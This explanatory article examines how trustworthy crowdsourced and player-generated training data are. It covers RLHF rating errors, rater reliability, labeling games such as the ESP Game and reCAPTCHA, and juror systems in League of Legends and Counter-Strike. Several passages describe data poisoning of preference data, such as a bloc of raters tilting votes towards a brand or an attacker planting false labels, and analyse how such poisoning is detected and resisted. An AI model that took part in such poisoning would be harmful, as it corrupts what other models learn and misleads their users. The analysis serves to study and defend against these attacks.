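# Can Crowdsourced and Player-Generated Training Data Be Trusted? Manipulation, Incentives and Source Reliability

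## What are crowdsourced and player-generated training data?

Crowdsourced training data are the labels, judgements and writing that an AI developer gathers from large numbers of people outside its staff. Player-generated data are the moves, chat, tags or drawings that people produce while playing games. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it to imitate examples and to earn higher scores, and people supply much of the raw material for those examples and scores. A contributor is anyone whose labels, ratings, text or play become training data, whether that person works for pay, volunteers, uses a chatbot or plays a game.

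Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in 2005. Researchers used it to build ImageNet (2009), a huge collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 the neural network AlexNet showed how well a model trained on those photographs could perform. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) dates the deep-learning era from AlexNet, and a second era from 2018, when the language model BERT drew on bulk internet text. Developers of chat assistants then went back to paying people for their judgements. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Specialist vendors now run much of this work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the 2026 price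 of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and notes that buyers must book mathematics or coding work weeks ahead.

### The signals and the people behind them

A training signal is any human output that developers adjust a model to match or to score well on.

| Signal | Who makes it | What they get | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and written model answers | Crowd workers, contractors | Pay per task or per hour | Supervised training |
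| Preference comparisons (which of two answers is better) | Contractors, sometimes users | Pay; for users, the service itself | Reward model or DPO |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes | Users | Perhaps a better product later | Preference training, or evaluation only |
| Conversations | Users | Help with their own task | Prompts and examples for later training |
| Recorded play | Players | Enjoyment, wins, game currency | Supervised training by imitation |
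| Public web text | Volunteers, posters, publishers | Interest, company, reputation, income | Pretraining |

External incentives are what a contributor gains from an answer besides its being true, such as money, game currency or a won match. They can vary widely within one row of the table. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which rewards speed. Labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

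Users are unpaid and may not know that they are contributing. OpenAI took many of InstructGPT's prompts from customers of its Playground, a web page for trying out models, and showed them a recurring notice that it might train on their data. It did not use data from customers who ran its models in production. Models can also learn by imitating recorded play. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server. Researchers have also gathered dialogue between Minecraft players, and a few games exist mainly to collect labels.

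Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's posters write without being asked to produce training data. Santy and colleagues count this as a strength, since people contribute to these sites because they find it meaningful or sociable. But the web also contains plenty of junk. Santy and colleagues note that the filtering used to build DataComp-LM, a research collection of web text, discards 99% of the data.

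### From human judgement to model behaviour

In pretraining, which comes first, the developer runs web text through the model and, at each point, adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. Supervised training applies the same idea to chosen examples, such as a photograph labeled "dog" or a question with a contractor's answer. Training adjusts the model toward a wrong word, label or answer as strongly as toward a right one, because the calculation includes no check for correctness.

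Good answers take time to write, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. To turn such comparisons into something a computer can optimise, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores a and b:

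P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If a is 2 and b is 1, the probability is about 0.73, so roughly 73 people in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers, adjusting it to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it assigned to the answer a person chose. The strength of each adjustment to the gap between the two scores is 1 − P. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, a vote for A has strength 0.27 and a vote for B has strength 0.73. The vote that contradicts the current scores therefore has almost three times the effect of the one that agrees, whether that vote is dishonest or corrects a mistake.

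Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained a pretrained model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, for 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split the rankings into pairs and trained a reward model on them.
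3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept the model close to where it stood after step 1.

Nobody labelled the answers in step 3. The reward model scored them in place of the contractors, so the contractors' habits influenced answers that none of them had read. The training had a considerable effect, as labelers preferred a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

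Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. For each answer in a pair, the developer compares the probability p that the model now gives it with the probability p₀ from before preference training. The quantity k × log(p / p₀), where k is a constant the developer sets, replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then widens the gap between the chosen answer and the rejected one. This method is simpler and needs less computation, though it leaves no separate scorer that a developer could test for odd preferences before they shape the chatbot. A related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, can use single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

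### One rating task, four ways to fail

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists simple human mistakes and deliberate poisoning by individual evaluators as separate problems. Biases that many raters share and answers from people who never did the task fall between these two.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat. A hundred raters choose the better of two replies, one short and correct, the other long, warm and wrong.

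**Honest error** is a mistake by a rater who is trying to answer correctly, such as misreading the question or hitting the wrong button. Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking A, the better reply. A then gets about 70 of every 100 votes. The majority is right 78% of the time with three raters, 92% with eleven, and about 98% with 25. In the data, these mistakes look random. They are more common on hard pairs but otherwise unrelated to anything about the replies.

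Real raters come fairly close to this. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, a single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 77% of the time. If the labelers had made independent errors around a fixed right answer, the majority would have matched it 81% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes the labelers shared, and some from using the researchers' choices as the standard, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

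They usually bought one label per comparison, because this gave them more comparisons for the money. The averaging then happens inside the reward model, across thousands of pairs. Random votes pull scores closer together without reversing their order. If half of all votes were random, the 0.73 in the earlier example would fall to 0.62 and the score gap would shrink from 1 to 0.47. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results consistent with this. With 25% random labels, a reward model picked the better answer 80.4% of the time on a standard benchmark. Its accuracy was 75.7% with 50% random labels, 72.2% with 75%, and 53.2%, near chance, when all labels were random.

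**Systematic bias** also comes from sincere raters, but their errors lean in the same direction. If raters like length and warmth, B might get 60 votes out of 100. Asking a thousand people would give it about 600, which would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. This kind of bias shows up in the data as a link between votes and a feature that shouldn't matter. Lambert lists several documented examples, including long answers, certain formatting, a strong opening and flattery. Some consistent errors are harmless. In the *Beyond Binary Preferences* experiments, a systematic shift in the ratings barely changed accuracy. A bias does harm when it favours one reply over the other, as the preference for length does here.

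**Low-effort answers** come from people who guess, copy or let an AI model do the work. Suppose 30 of the hundred raters always click the reply on the left, while the other 70 read both replies and correctly choose A 70% of the time. If the website always puts B on the left, A gets 49 votes and B gets 51. If it shuffles the sides, the clickers split evenly and A wins 64 to 36. Shuffling makes the clickers' votes random, so collecting more votes can overcome their effect. It doesn't help when raters paste both replies into the same AI model and copy its verdict, because they all make the same mistakes.

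**Strategic or malicious answers** come from raters who have a motive to answer falsely. Suppose reply B recommends a brand of rice cooker, and 30 of the 100 raters work for the maker. The count is again 49 to 51, but this time shuffling does not help, because the 30 vote for B wherever it appears. If honest raters are right 70% of the time, a bloc like this wins once (1 − f) × 0.7 falls below one half, where f is the bloc's share of the raters. That happens when f is just under 29%. Its members can build up a clean record by answering carefully on every other task. In data poisoning, the false answers are meant to change what the trained model does.

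Totals like the two 49–51 results can't show whether raters clicked idly or took part in a campaign. To find out, whoever runs the task would need the screen positions, the timings or the raters' other answers.

Some ratings fit none of these descriptions well, because the rater has no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one person who had scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 57% of them the content offered no basis for a stable preference. Such inconsistency would average out if it were symmetric, but in a second dataset, on how harmful prompts are, it skewed in one direction. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point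 scale, and removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI-made data are the reverse. That may hold as a comparison, but the harm ratings suggest that even a low bias in human data can change the majority verdict.

### Contributors, answers and sources

A contributor's reliability is how often they answer correctly over the long run. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses the difference between two items' scores to predict which one a rater will choose. The modified formula multiplies that difference by a number for each worker: 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for someone who picks at random and −1 for someone who tends to pick the worse item. When the score difference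 is 1, these workers choose the better item 73%, 50% and 27% of the time. The plain formula treats all workers alike. The researchers tested it on 250,249 comparisons of people's ages from photographs, adding simulated raters who clicked at random, always chose one side or inverted their answers. Its rankings became substantially worse as the share of these raters rose to 44.4%.

Estimates of real raters' reliability vary widely. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports a mean of 0.646 for the raters behind MultiPref, a public preference dataset, with some scoring below 0.4; about 0.5 corresponds to guessing. In the smaller group behind HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, scores range from 0.479 to 0.699. A low score shows that a rater's answers depart from the pattern in everyone else's. That rater could be a saboteur or a careful person with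 unusual taste.

A single answer can be better or worse than its author's average. The random clicker is right half the time, and the rice-cooker employee may be right about everything except rice cookers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that conditions during a rating session shift even a sincere rater's labels in a consistent direction. Discarding all of a person's answers can therefore remove good ones along with bad ones. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the workers who agreed least with the rest, their reward model did not improve, presumably because those workers' answers still held some information.

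A source is a platform, a vendor, a website or a finished dataset, and its reliability depends on how its contributors' errors combine. Twenty-five mediocre raters who make independent mistakes can be more accurate together than a panel of experts who tend to make the same mistakes. But a hundred accounts that agree may all belong to one person. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each user ID for InstructGPT, but a person with fifty accounts could get around that limit. Someone may also alter a sound answer after its author submits it. Buyers often struggle to notice any of this because, as *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) points out, a model's owner usually lacks a full record of who made each piece of its preference data and what happened to it afterwards.

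## When does playing a game produce honest data?

A player who wants to win will do whatever scores points. If the surest way to score is to give a true answer, a developer can get honest data from people who have no interest in the data. Researchers have been building games on this principle since the early 2000s. More recently, AI companies have begun training on recordings of ordinary play, from games whose scoring nobody designed to produce training data.

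### Matching a stranger

In 2003 computers could not reliably tell what was in a photograph, and labelling pictures by hand was slow and expensive. Von Ahn and Dabbish, in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), turned the work into an online guessing game for two, the ESP Game:

1. The server paired players at random. Partners could not talk or find out who the other was.
2. Both saw the same image and typed guesses, without seeing their partner's.
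3. Once both had typed the same word, they scored points, the server saved the word as a label, and the next image appeared.
4. A pair had two and a half minutes to match on up to 15 images, with a large bonus for finishing the set.

The players only had to type the same word as their partner, not describe the image. Since the image was all that the two strangers had in common, a word about it was the best guess for both of them. Someone who typed "giraffe" for a picture of a handbag would earn nothing unless their partner typed it too.

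The first word that players agree on tends to be general, such as "man". The server therefore showed each agreed word to later pairs as a taboo word, which they could not use. An image could have up to six taboo words, and one had "dog", "leash", "German", "Shepard", "standing" and "canine".

The scheme fails if players agree in advance on what to type, such as "a" for every image. Random pairing makes this hard for a small group. If 5% of players are colluding, only one pair in 400 will consist of two colluders, but if half are, one pair in four will. Von Ahn and Dabbish also refused to pair players who shared an internet address, and started games only every 30 seconds so that friends could not get paired by logging in together. A sudden fall in the average time partners take to agree on a word would reveal mass collusion, and the server could then replace live partners with recordings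 of earlier games.

In four months, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Fifteen young adults who had not played then judged the first six labels on each of 20 images. They would have used 85% of the labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and thought that 1.7% had nothing to do with the image. The test was small, but it suggests that few of the early players cheated.

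### Why players settle on obvious words

A label can be true and still add little information. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, Jain and Parkes (2013) worked out what players would do if they cared only about the score. In their model, each image has a set of relevant words, some common in English and some rare. A player first chooses between low effort, which yields only common words, and high effort, which draws on the whole set. The player then decides in what order to type the words that came to mind.

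The ESP Game gave the same points for every match, and a quick match left more time for the next image. Jain and Parkes proved that under those rules it is an equilibrium for both players to make little effort and enter the most common words first, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If a player's partner is likely to think of "dog" and unlikely to think of "Alsatian", starting with "Alsatian" wastes time. Low effort is still the best response to a partner who thinks hard but types common words first, so one player's extra effort gives the other no reason to try harder.

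In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argued that labels in the Google Image Labeler, Google's version of the game, were often predictable from the ones already there. Jain and Parkes describe how the three tested this with a program that guessed from the taboo words alone, without seeing the images. On images with at least one taboo word, it agreed with a human player 81% of the time. Taboo words were supposed to push players towards more detailed labels, but they also gave hints. Someone who saw "man" on the list could try "guy" without looking at the picture. A match therefore didn't reliably show that either player had looked carefully.

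Jain and Parkes also analysed a version in which players prefer to match on rare words and no longer care about speed. Typing the rarest words first then becomes an equilibrium. High effort is also an equilibrium if word frequencies follow the usual pattern of English (the second most common word is about half as frequent as the most common, the third about a third) and each step towards rarer words earns a fixed number of extra points. But a designer doesn't know in advance which words suit an image, so Jain and Parkes suggest adjusting the points later, once more people have played. Google gave more points for descriptive labels, though Weber and colleagues thought the difference was too small.

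### A known word beside an unknown one

reCAPTCHA was not a game, but it also got useful work out of people who wanted something else. Many websites ask visitors to type distorted text to prove that they are not programs. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), used words from scanned books and newspapers that text-recognition software had failed to read. Each visitor saw two words in random order. The server knew the answer to one, the control word, and only that answer decided whether the visitor got in. Both words were hard to read, so visitors had little way of telling which one counted, and the safe course was to type both correctly. The control word is an example of a gold question, a task with a known answer mixed in to test contributors.

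reCAPTCHA showed each unknown word to several people. It counted a human reading as one vote and a program's guess as half a vote, and accepted a spelling once it had 2.5 votes. Three people who agreed were enough, as were two people and one program. On 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, this method was 99.1% accurate, compared with 83.5% for ordinary text-recognition software. The service deciphered over 440 million words in its first year.

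Von Ahn and colleagues considered whether attackers could poison the data. A false answer would become a control word only if three users in a row gave it and also passed their own control words. They put the odds of guessing three control words at one in 10<sup>15</sup>, but that figure applies to a program that cannot read. People can read the control word and type nonsense for the other. To get the nonsense accepted, though, several of them would have to receive the same unknown word and recognise it as the unknown one. A small group would rarely manage this, because there are more than a billion challenges a year.

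### Role-playing with a model

Conversation is harder to score than single words because many different replies can be good. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at Facebook collected dialogue through LIGHT, a free text game set in a fantasy world. They paired each player with a dialogue model, gave both a character and a location, and had them exchange six lines each. They then trained a new model on the lines that players had typed, put it into the game and collected more. They ran three rounds of training, testing each model on whether it could pick the line a person had written from among 20.

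| Round | Training data | Accuracy on players' conversations | Accuracy on crowd workers' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crowd workers' dialogue only | 81.61% | 87.12% |
| 2 | The same, plus 50,982 examples from players | 84.60% | 87.65% |
| 3 | The same, plus 180,010 more from players | 87.63% | 87.72% |

The resulting dataset has 13,188 players and 41,131 training episodes (separate conversations). Players received no money, and the only collection cost was advertising, which came to about one fifth of the crowd-worker price per utterance.

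Accuracy rose by six points on players' conversations but by just over half a point on crowd workers', so much of the gain came from learning how this game's players talk. Players wrote "ur" 93 times as often as the crowd workers and "stab" 8.5 times as often, and mentioned farms about half as often. Their data may be sincere, but a developer who wanted a model to discuss farming would do better with the crowd workers' data.

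Shuster and colleagues also measured how often players went on to another conversation, which ranged from 68% to 75% depending on the model. Adding the game data to training raised the rate by a modest 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7, while giving players three ways to continue instead of one raised it by 3.3 points. The rate was 3.2 points lower for models with 622 million parameters than for models with 90 million. When crowd workers tested a larger model against a smaller one, the larger model contradicted itself less and stayed on topic more, but they marked its lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often. How long players stay is a measure of fun, and a developer who chose models by it alone would have picked the smaller model, even though it contradicted itself and went off topic more.

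After every line, players also saw a star score, which counted towards a leaderboard and collectable badges. Another model awarded the stars by ranking the player's line against a large stock of lines from the training data, according to how well each fitted the conversation so far. A line in the top 100 earned four stars, the top 1,000 three and the top 2,000 two.

Players therefore earn more stars for lines to which the scoring model assigns a high probability. A player who wants badges can write stock phrases that suit the character, while a witty or surprising reply may lose stars. If many players wrote stock phrases, the next model would learn more of the lines that the previous one already rated as likely.

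Shuster and colleagues found that training on lines from higher-scoring conversations gave better accuracy. But they had built the game's test sets only from conversations with at least nine stars, so part of this gain may come from using the same scorer to choose both the training lines and the test. The crowd workers' conversations are a fairer test because they weren't selected by stars. On those, accuracy rose from 86.59% with training lines from six-star conversations to 87.11% with lines from 16-star ones. When the researchers removed all training data below nine stars, accuracy on players' conversations fell from 87.06% to 85.38%. Stars seem to be a weak sign of useful training data, and low-scoring lines still helped. The players' heavy use of slang also suggests that most of them weren't imitating the crowd workers' prose used to train the scorer. The researchers did not compare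 players who chased stars with players who ignored them, so we don't know how common star-chasing was.

### Checking puzzles without an answer key

Borderlands Science is a puzzle inside *Borderlands 3*, a commercial shooting game. Players help biologists line up about a million fragments of genetic code from gut bacteria so that corresponding parts share a column, which helps the biologists work out how the bacteria are related. Players see columns of coloured bricks, each colour standing for one of the four chemical letters in the code, and insert a limited number of gaps to bring the bricks level with matching guides. *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game* (Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari et al., 2024) reports over 4 million players and more than 135 million solved puzzles.

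The puzzles had no answer key, so the researchers relied on several checks. A simple AI player tried each puzzle first, and its result set the score people had to reach before moving on. About 43 people solved each puzzle. The researchers then discarded roughly two thirds of the solutions because they scored well below the best one or differed greatly from the typical one. They counted the rest as votes on where the existing alignment was wrong.

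A discarded solution may still have been an honest attempt. Some players will have tried hard and done less well, and a filter that favours typical answers can also remove an unusual one that is right. *Phylo* (2012) describes an older alignment game whose server puts each player's solution back into the full alignment and keeps it if the result is better. This method doesn't penalise unusual solutions, but it still depends on the scoring formula.

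Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues also looked for evidence from outside the game. They built a family tree of the bacteria from the players' alignment and found that its distance from an established reference tree was 48.4, against 65.0 for the best automated method they compared. However, they had tuned their alignment on such tree measures, so this result somewhat overstates its quality. They also tested how well each tree distinguished people by 74 traits, such as diabetes and diet. The players' tree reached a higher level of statistical significance than the reference tree on 13 traits and a lower one on 10. The players clearly improved on the automated alignments, but their lead over the established tree is small.

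These players had little reason to cheat. They had watched a short video about the research, they could win outfits for their characters, and many liked the puzzles. McGill Delve's *When gamers become part of the AI supply chain* describes a study of their motives by Setareh Farajollahzadeh and Rob Glew, who found that targets set too low drove away more players than targets set too high. A demanding minimum score can therefore improve the data and help keep players. Santy and colleagues warn that rewards can crowd out the interest people already had, but some players continued for hundreds of puzzles after earning every prize.

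### Training on ordinary play

Developers now also want recordings of people playing whatever games they like. Recorded play can train world models, which predict how a scene will respond to an action, and game-playing agents can then practise inside those models (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*). Medal, a platform for sharing game clips, has more than 15 million monthly users, who record over 2.5 billion clips a year. It supplies clips to its sister company, General Intuition, with descriptions of the player's actions ("player moved forward") and of events ("goal was scored"). Investors valued General Intuition at $2.3 billion in June 2026 (GamesBeat, *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*).

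It is hard to lie in such a recording, because the player's action produced what appears on the screen. The bias comes from which moments people choose to share. GamesBeat writes that players post clips to show off their skill, and the World Economic Forum, in *General Intuition*, calls each one an "action-packed highlight". Suppose a risky jump succeeds one time in ten, and players upload half of their successes but only 1% of their failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and nine failures reach the platform. A model trained on those clips would learn that the jump works about 85% of the time, and adding more clips chosen in the same way would not correct the error.

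This could matter a great deal for an agent that has to decide whether to jump. It matters less for a model that only needs to learn what a jump looks like. Highlights also contain skilled moves that ordinary sessions rarely show.

Footage also contains graphics that are not part of the game world, such as health bars, maps and streamers' logos. Shen, Jin and Chen (2026), in *GAME2WORLD Engine*, trained the same video model on two versions of 5,442 clips, one clean and one with such graphics added. The model trained on the clean version scored 6.83% higher on an automated quality measure, with most of the gain in how things moved. Checking players' honesty would not have caught this problem, because no player did anything wrong.

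How much players know about the use of their data varies widely. LIGHT required people to agree to the public release of their messages when they entered the game, and Borderlands Science explained its purpose in the opening video. Medal's users can opt out in the settings, which the company says removes all their past data. But not opting out is weak evidence of consent, because a user may never have heard of the arrangement. Removing clips from a dataset also doesn't undo training that has already used them.

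General Intuition is also preparing a service called Nerve that pays adults to play set games. Under its draft *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026), dated 13 May, players know that they are producing training data. The company records the screen and every key press, and keeps the recordings indefinitely, even after a player closes the account. Recording set tasks should reduce the bias towards highlights, but payment gives people a reason to let a program play for them. To catch this, the draft provides for checks on the rhythm and timing of key presses. The recordings may also include voice chat with teammates who may never have seen the policy.

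### When such designs work

The first requirement is that nobody gains from a false answer, inside the game or outside it. The ESP Game meets this requirement when players label a picture of a handbag, because a wrong label helps no one. If a shop could sell more handbags by influencing the labels, it would have a reason to lie, and pairing players at random would protect the data only while the shop's accounts were a small share of the players. In some games, players can win by lying, so the scoring itself rewards false answers.

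The score must also be hard to earn without doing the task. Developers can test this by building a player that skips the task, as Weber and colleagues did with the program that never saw an image. If that player scores well, a bored human can do the same. Developers also need to check the data against evidence that players could not influence and that developers did not use for tuning, as von Ahn and colleagues did when they checked reCAPTCHA against professional transcripts.

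Making a task more fun can make each answer less useful. Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues found that their puzzle, Borderlands Science, kept players far better than Phylo, but each solution contributed less. A few hundred Phylo puzzles can improve a small alignment, whereas Borderlands Science needed millions. That volume helps only if the players' mistakes are largely independent.

Developers don't control the scoring in ordinary recordings, and their main task is to find out what is missing from them. A random sample of complete sessions, recorded with the players' agreement, would show how often the jump fails. Developers could then give the uploaded failures more weight in training, if players had uploaded enough of them.

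## What happens when players gain by giving false answers?

Players earned nothing for a wrong label in the ESP Game, but other games have rewarded false answers with currency, rare creatures or a better chance of winning. Four well-documented cases come from League of Legends, Counter-Strike, Pokémon GO and the board game Diplomacy.

### A jury paid to agree

League of Legends is an online game in which two teams of five, usually strangers, try to destroy each other's base. Its developer, Riot Games, was receiving tens of thousands of complaints a day about abusive players, more than its staff could handle. In May 2011, Riot opened the Tribunal, where players voted to punish or pardon the accused. In a press release reprinted in MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal* (2011), Riot promised jurors who voted with the majority Influence Points, which buy new characters.

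Before the launch, Kotaku described the rules Riot had planned to limit cheating. Jurors needed the highest player level and could not choose their cases or contact each other. They had to spend at least 60 seconds on each case and type a set of characters before voting, to keep out bots. Riot would assume that the majority was correct, and jurors who kept voting with the minority would lose the right to vote.

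Those rules stop jurors from clicking quickly, but they don't make it worthwhile to read the case. Suppose 80% of Tribunal verdicts are "punish". A juror who always votes "punish" without reading anything earns the reward in 80 cases out of 100, while one who studies the chat logs and matches the majority 85% of the time earns it in 85. Riot paid five points per majority vote, which Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, valued at about two US cents. Careful reading would therefore earn about ten cents more per 100 cases. If it took five minutes a case, the careful juror would earn 51 points an hour, compared with 240 for the juror who reads nothing and only waits out the 60 seconds.

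The reward can also encourage a juror who has read the case to vote against her own judgement. Suppose she thinks the accused is innocent but sees a 70% chance that the majority will vote to punish. Voting to punish gives her a 70% chance of the reward, while voting honestly gives her 30%. This strategic misreporting makes the majority a worse guide for everyone else. Even if nine in ten careful jurors would pardon an innocent player, the verdict becomes "punish" once more than 44% of the jury votes that way blindly.

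The real figures were close to the hypothetical ones. For *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) collected the Tribunal's public records in April 2013. The records covered 1.46 million cases and over 10 million player reports. Jurors had punished the accused in 80.9% of cases in North America, 86.0% in Western Europe and 85.0% in South Korea. Across the three regions, someone who always voted "punish" would have matched about 84% of verdicts.

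That doesn't prove that the jurors were careless. A player came before the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports, so most of the accused may well have deserved punishment. Blackburn and Kwak also showed that the verdicts depended on what was in the cases. They used a program to predict verdicts from 534 facts about each case, including match statistics, player reports and how pleasant the words in the chat were. The most informative fact was the pleasantness of the accused player's own words. Blind voters can't have been a majority on every jury, because then there would have been no pardons, but they may still have decided close cases.

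Blackburn and Kwak say the program tells guilty from innocent behaviour "about 80% of the time". This comes from an AUC of 0.80, which means that if you pick one punished and one pardoned player at random, the program gives the punished one the higher score 80% of the time. This is different from the share of verdicts the program got right, since a program that chose "punish" in every case would get 84% of verdicts right but have an AUC of only 0.5.

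Blackburn and Kwak suggested that their program could replace the jurors "with no real sacrifice in accuracy". They relied on a 2013 talk in which Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behaviour, said that the Tribunal and Riot's staff agreed on about 80% of cases and that the staff were less lenient. But the 80% agreement and the AUC of 0.80 are different measures, and nobody had compared the program with the staff's decisions. If "less lenient" means that the staff punished more than 84% of the accused, a juror who always voted "punish" would have agreed with them more often than the Tribunal did.

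The reports behind each case could also be biased. Players accused of dying on purpose or helping the enemy had won fewer than 15% of the matches they were reported for, and a losing team has a motive to find someone to blame. Jurors pardoned accused players on losing teams less often, although Kwak and colleagues had expected them to recognize this motive and pardon those players more often. Perhaps more of the accusations from lost matches were true, or perhaps the jurors, who could see the result, shared the reporters' resentment. The number of reports from teammates was the second most informative input to Blackburn and Kwak's program, so a group of friends reporting a player out of spite could have made the program more likely to classify that player as guilty.

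Riot did withdraw the currency. In September 2012 it announced a "large-scale experiment to replace IP rewards" (IP being Influence Points), according to *New Tribunal Features* (2012), a post on the League of Legends news site Surrender at 20. Jurors would instead get a page showing how their past cases had turned out and a ladder ranking them against other jurors. A month later, Riot said the purpose was more accurate voting and better feedback (Surrender at 20, 2012). Jurors probably still aimed to match the Tribunal's verdict, because the ladder gave bonus points for a run of "correct" votes and there was no other verdict to compare a vote with.

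Riot's statements about bias seem to conflict. In October 2012 it said that the Tribunal had rarely banned innocent players but had more often let toxic ones go, and it made the system less lenient. In 2015, Lin wrote that jurors had been biased towards negative votes because they saw only examples of bad behaviour (Kotaku (2015)). Both could be true, since jurors may have judged people more harshly than they would have in a mixed set of cases and still been more lenient than Riot's staff. Lin attributed the bias to the choice of cases rather than the reward for agreement. No published experiment separates the two effects, which would require randomly assigning jurors to be paid either for agreement or at a flat rate.

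Riot suspended the Tribunal in early 2014. Lin's other reasons were that verdicts came too slowly to change behaviour and that the system was available only in English. He promised a new version, but a Riot employee later said the Tribunal would probably not return (*League of Legends Tribunal Probably Isn't Coming Back Soon*).

After about 100 million player votes, Riot used machine learning to work out which words and behaviours players considered negative, according to SiliconANGLE's *How League of Legends fights player abuse with machine learning* (2015). Lin said abuse had fallen to 2% of matches, though he credited game design and community policies as well as the machine learning.

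A model trained only on Tribunal cases would give an 84% probability of guilt to someone whose chat log contained no evidence either way. For an ordinary player, the right probability might be nearer 2%. A developer can correct for this by adding ordinary matches to the training data or by adjusting the model's probabilities, but neither step would remove mistakes that jurors made because they expected guilt.

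### Jurors and a machine in a loop

In *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooting game, some players cheat with programs that aim for them or let them see opponents through walls. Players can report suspects to Overwatch, a tool in which other players watch a replay and vote on whether the suspect cheated. The game's developer, Valve, used these verdicts to train a neural network called VACnet, which Valve programmer John McDonald described at a conference in 2018.

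VACnet takes 140 shots from a window of eight rounds and estimates how likely a human juror would be to convict the player. The data for each shot include the weapon, the distance, whether the shot hit, and how the player's view moved from half a second before firing to a quarter of a second after. Valve then sends suspicious players to Overwatch, along with those that other players have reported. According to McDonald's figures in PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, jurors convicted in 15 to 30% of the cases that players submitted and in 80 to 95% of the ones from VACnet.

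A player who has just lost can take revenge on the winner with a false report, but we can't tell from the low conviction rate how many players did so, because honest mistakes and careless accusations also end in acquittal. Someone who dies to an extraordinary shot may sincerely suspect a cheat. McDonald said that the rate varied with the time of year and whether the game was on sale, which suggests that honest mistakes by newcomers played a part. Some of the reported players may also have cheated too subtly for jurors to be sure.

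The reports did little harm to the training data because Valve used the jurors' verdicts as labels, not the reports themselves. If it had labeled every reported player a cheater, at least 70% of the labels would have contradicted the jurors' verdicts.

VACnet's 80 to 95% conviction rate shows how well the network predicts jurors' verdicts, but jurors could be wrong. If they tended to mistake an unusual but honest style of aiming for cheating, VACnet would learn to send them players who aim that way. The jurors would convict again, and Valve would add the new verdicts to the training data. The conviction rate would stay high even though these verdicts were wrong.

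The loop could also recreate the Tribunal's problem. In a hypothetical pool, half the cases come from players and end in conviction 20% of the time, and half come from VACnet and end in conviction 90% of the time. Jurors would convict in 55% of all cases. If VACnet supplied nine cases in ten, they would convict in 83%. A juror could then match most verdicts by convicting everyone, and that juror's votes would count for more in any system that gave more weight to jurors who agreed with past verdicts.

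Valve kept player reports partly for this reason. McDonald said that because VACnet supplemented the reports instead of replacing them, jurors could identify new kinds of cheating and the network could learn from their verdicts. Without the reports, it would have received labels only for play it already suspected. Cheaters also respond to detection, since they gain by making their play look honest. When Valve quietly introduced VACnet to a two-against-two mode, jurors convicted in 99% of its cases for a while, but McDonald said that such rates last only until cheaters adapt. Valve therefore retrained the network regularly, and it picked up new cheats within hours, according to the abstract of McDonald's talk, GDC Vault's *Robocalypse Now*. The abstract also reports that certain kinds of cheating fell by a factor of one hundred. This drop is better evidence than the conviction rate, but it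 depends on how Valve counted the cheats.

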